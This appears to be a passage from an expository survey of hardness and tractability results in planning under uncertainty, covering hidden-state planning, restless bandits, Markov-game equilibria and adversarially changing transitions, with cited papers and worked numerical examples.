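Some useful links remain tractable. Grand-Clément describes a model called *lightning does not strike twice*, in which the probabilities can depart from their usual values at most *k* times. If the agent can see each departure, the count so far becomes part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. With $k=1$, the model fits the earlier example of a road crew on one of two bridges. It gives the correct 45% chance of two smooth crossings, whereas the rectangular set gave 25%. But the driver has to see whether the crew is there, because a crossing can also be rough without a crew.

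Uncertain rewards can also make a problem hard. If the adversary chooses both rewards and transitions, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even when the choices in different states are independent. With independent choices, the problem is tractable if rewards don't depend on the next state and the ambiguity set is convex. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem is tractable whenever the ambiguity set is convex, even if rewards are linked across states.

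Links between states also stop mattering if the adversary chooses again at every step after seeing the current state, because the problem then reduces to a rectangular one. If the adversary must choose before seeing the state, it has to plan with a belief about which state the agent is in.

### Planning with hidden states

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard when the agent can't fully observe the state and has to plan with a belief about it. The proof assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and has a limited number of steps.

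Their proof uses a game in which the agent and chance take turns setting yes/no variables. At the start, one condition is picked at random from a list and hidden from the agent, which loses if the final variables violate it. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be sure of winning only if it can satisfy all of them whatever chance does. Planning is hard partly because the right action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion possible histories of observations after 30 steps.

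Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a given value. An agent that discounts future rewards can still find a nearly optimal plan, because rewards far in the future add little to a plan's total value.

Approximation is practical when there are few hidden modes. If the agent observes everything except which of two modes holds, its belief is a single probability, which 101 values cover in steps of 1%. At the same resolution, three modes need 5,151 combinations of probabilities, and ten modes need about four trillion.

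A short memory also helps if the observations are informative enough. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) assumes that clearly different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different probabilities of what the agent will observe. Old evidence then soon stops affecting the belief, so the agent can plan as if its recent history were the state. With four actions and two observations, the last five steps have 32,768 possible histories. The memory needed grows slowly with the size of the problem and the required accuracy, so computing time grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem size.

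Limiting a policy's memory does not by itself make the problem easy to solve. Littman (1994) showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the policy must choose a fixed action for each current observation. A short history is also a poor substitute for the state if older evidence still matters.

### Restless bandits

The earlier calculation of how often to probe had only one alternative action. With many alternatives, the agent has to decide which one to check next. In a *restless bandit*, each action has its own state, which keeps changing whether or not the agent picks that action. Twenty routes with three possible traffic levels each have about 3.5 billion combined states.

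Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard when actions can change without the agent picking them, even if the agent knows all the transition probabilities. If actions changed only when picked, the problem would be much easier, because the agent could calculate a score for each action separately, called the Gittins index, and always pick the action with the highest score.

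Whittle (1988) proposed a similar score for restless bandits. An action's score is the extra reward for not picking it that would make the agent indifferent between the two choices. This score doesn't exist for every problem and isn't always optimal, but it often works well when there are many similar actions.

In *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems*, Guha, Munagala and Shi (2010) study a simpler case of restless bandits, in which each action is either on or off, switches at random, and reveals its state only when the agent picks it. They give a policy that is guaranteed to earn almost half of the best possible average reward. For general restless bandits, they note that finding an approximation with any useful guarantee is PSPACE-hard.

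### Equilibria in Markov games

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2006) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, and Chen and Deng (2006) extended the result to two players. Both results assume that the players know all the payoffs. If two players have exactly opposite interests, as in matching pennies, an equilibrium can be computed efficiently.

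A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), in which a shared signal coordinates the players, is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium and is tractable in a game with one state. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed that even an approximate CCE is PPAD-hard to find in discounted games with multiple states and two players who take turns, if each player's policy may depend only on the current state. Only one player acts in each state of such a game, so there are no simultaneous choices for a signal to coordinate, and a CCE of this type is also a Nash equilibrium.

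The problem becomes tractable again if the policies can also depend on the step. The players can then work backwards from a final step, solving one single-state game at a time, as Shi and colleagues' algorithm does. Discounted games have no final step, but with $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the highest possible return, so the players can treat step 44 as the final step and accept a small error.

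### Learning when an adversary changes the transitions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) studied an agent that must find a route through a road network in each episode. An adversary can change the roads and their losses between episodes, and the agent sees all of them after each episode. The aim is low static regret.

The obstacle here is computation rather than data. The agent can give every policy a weight and, after each episode, shift weight towards the policies that would have done well. Its regret over $T$ episodes with $N$ policies is then of the order of $\sqrt{T\log N}$. With 100 states and two actions in each, $N$ is about $10^{30}$, but $\log N$ is only 69. If losses are at most 1 per episode, the average regret after 10,000 episodes is about 0.08. But to achieve this, the agent has to update $10^{30}$ weights after every episode.

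They showed that finding an efficient algorithm with low regret is as hard as *learning parity with noise*. In that problem, the learner sees lists of random bits. For each list, it is told whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the answers are wrong. With 100 bits and 10% wrong answers, a few hundred examples are enough in principle to identify the subset. But the running time of the best known methods grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

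The problem becomes tractable if either the roads or the costs are random instead of adversarial, if the adversary uses only a few road networks, or if the agent competes with only a short list of policies. Another option is to aim only for the guaranteed reward, as Tian and colleagues' fast algorithm does, though it is still unknown whether an efficient method can reach a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

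### Are typical cases hard?

A worst-case result proves only that some instances are hard. In Papadimitriou and Peng's construction, every useful choice leads through the same small pool of elements, so one change can alter the value of a large share of them. In a real road network, closing a street mainly affects nearby trips. *Prioritised sweeping*, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, exploits this by first recalculating the states whose values are likely to change most. It can stop once the remaining changes are too small to matter.

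Programs have also solved many large instances of problems that are hard in general. Engineers routinely check computer chips using programs that solve logic problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, although such problems are NP-hard. For problems with hidden states, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) calculated values only for a sample of beliefs that the agent could reach. Their method, *point-based value iteration*, found a good policy for a game of robot tag with 870 states, far more than exact methods could handle.

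Papadimitriou and Peng caution that a worst-case result never settles how difficult a problem is, especially in deep learning. They still treat theirs as a warning because practitioners also find changing environments difficult. Their theorem doesn't cover agents that use a neural network or other approximation instead of a table, although they suspect that a similar result holds for those agents.

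Parity with noise is unusual because researchers believe it is hard even when the examples are random, and some encryption schemes rely on that difficulty. But the proof for adversarial transitions deliberately builds this problem into the roads and their costs, and ordinary traffic is unlikely to produce such a pattern.
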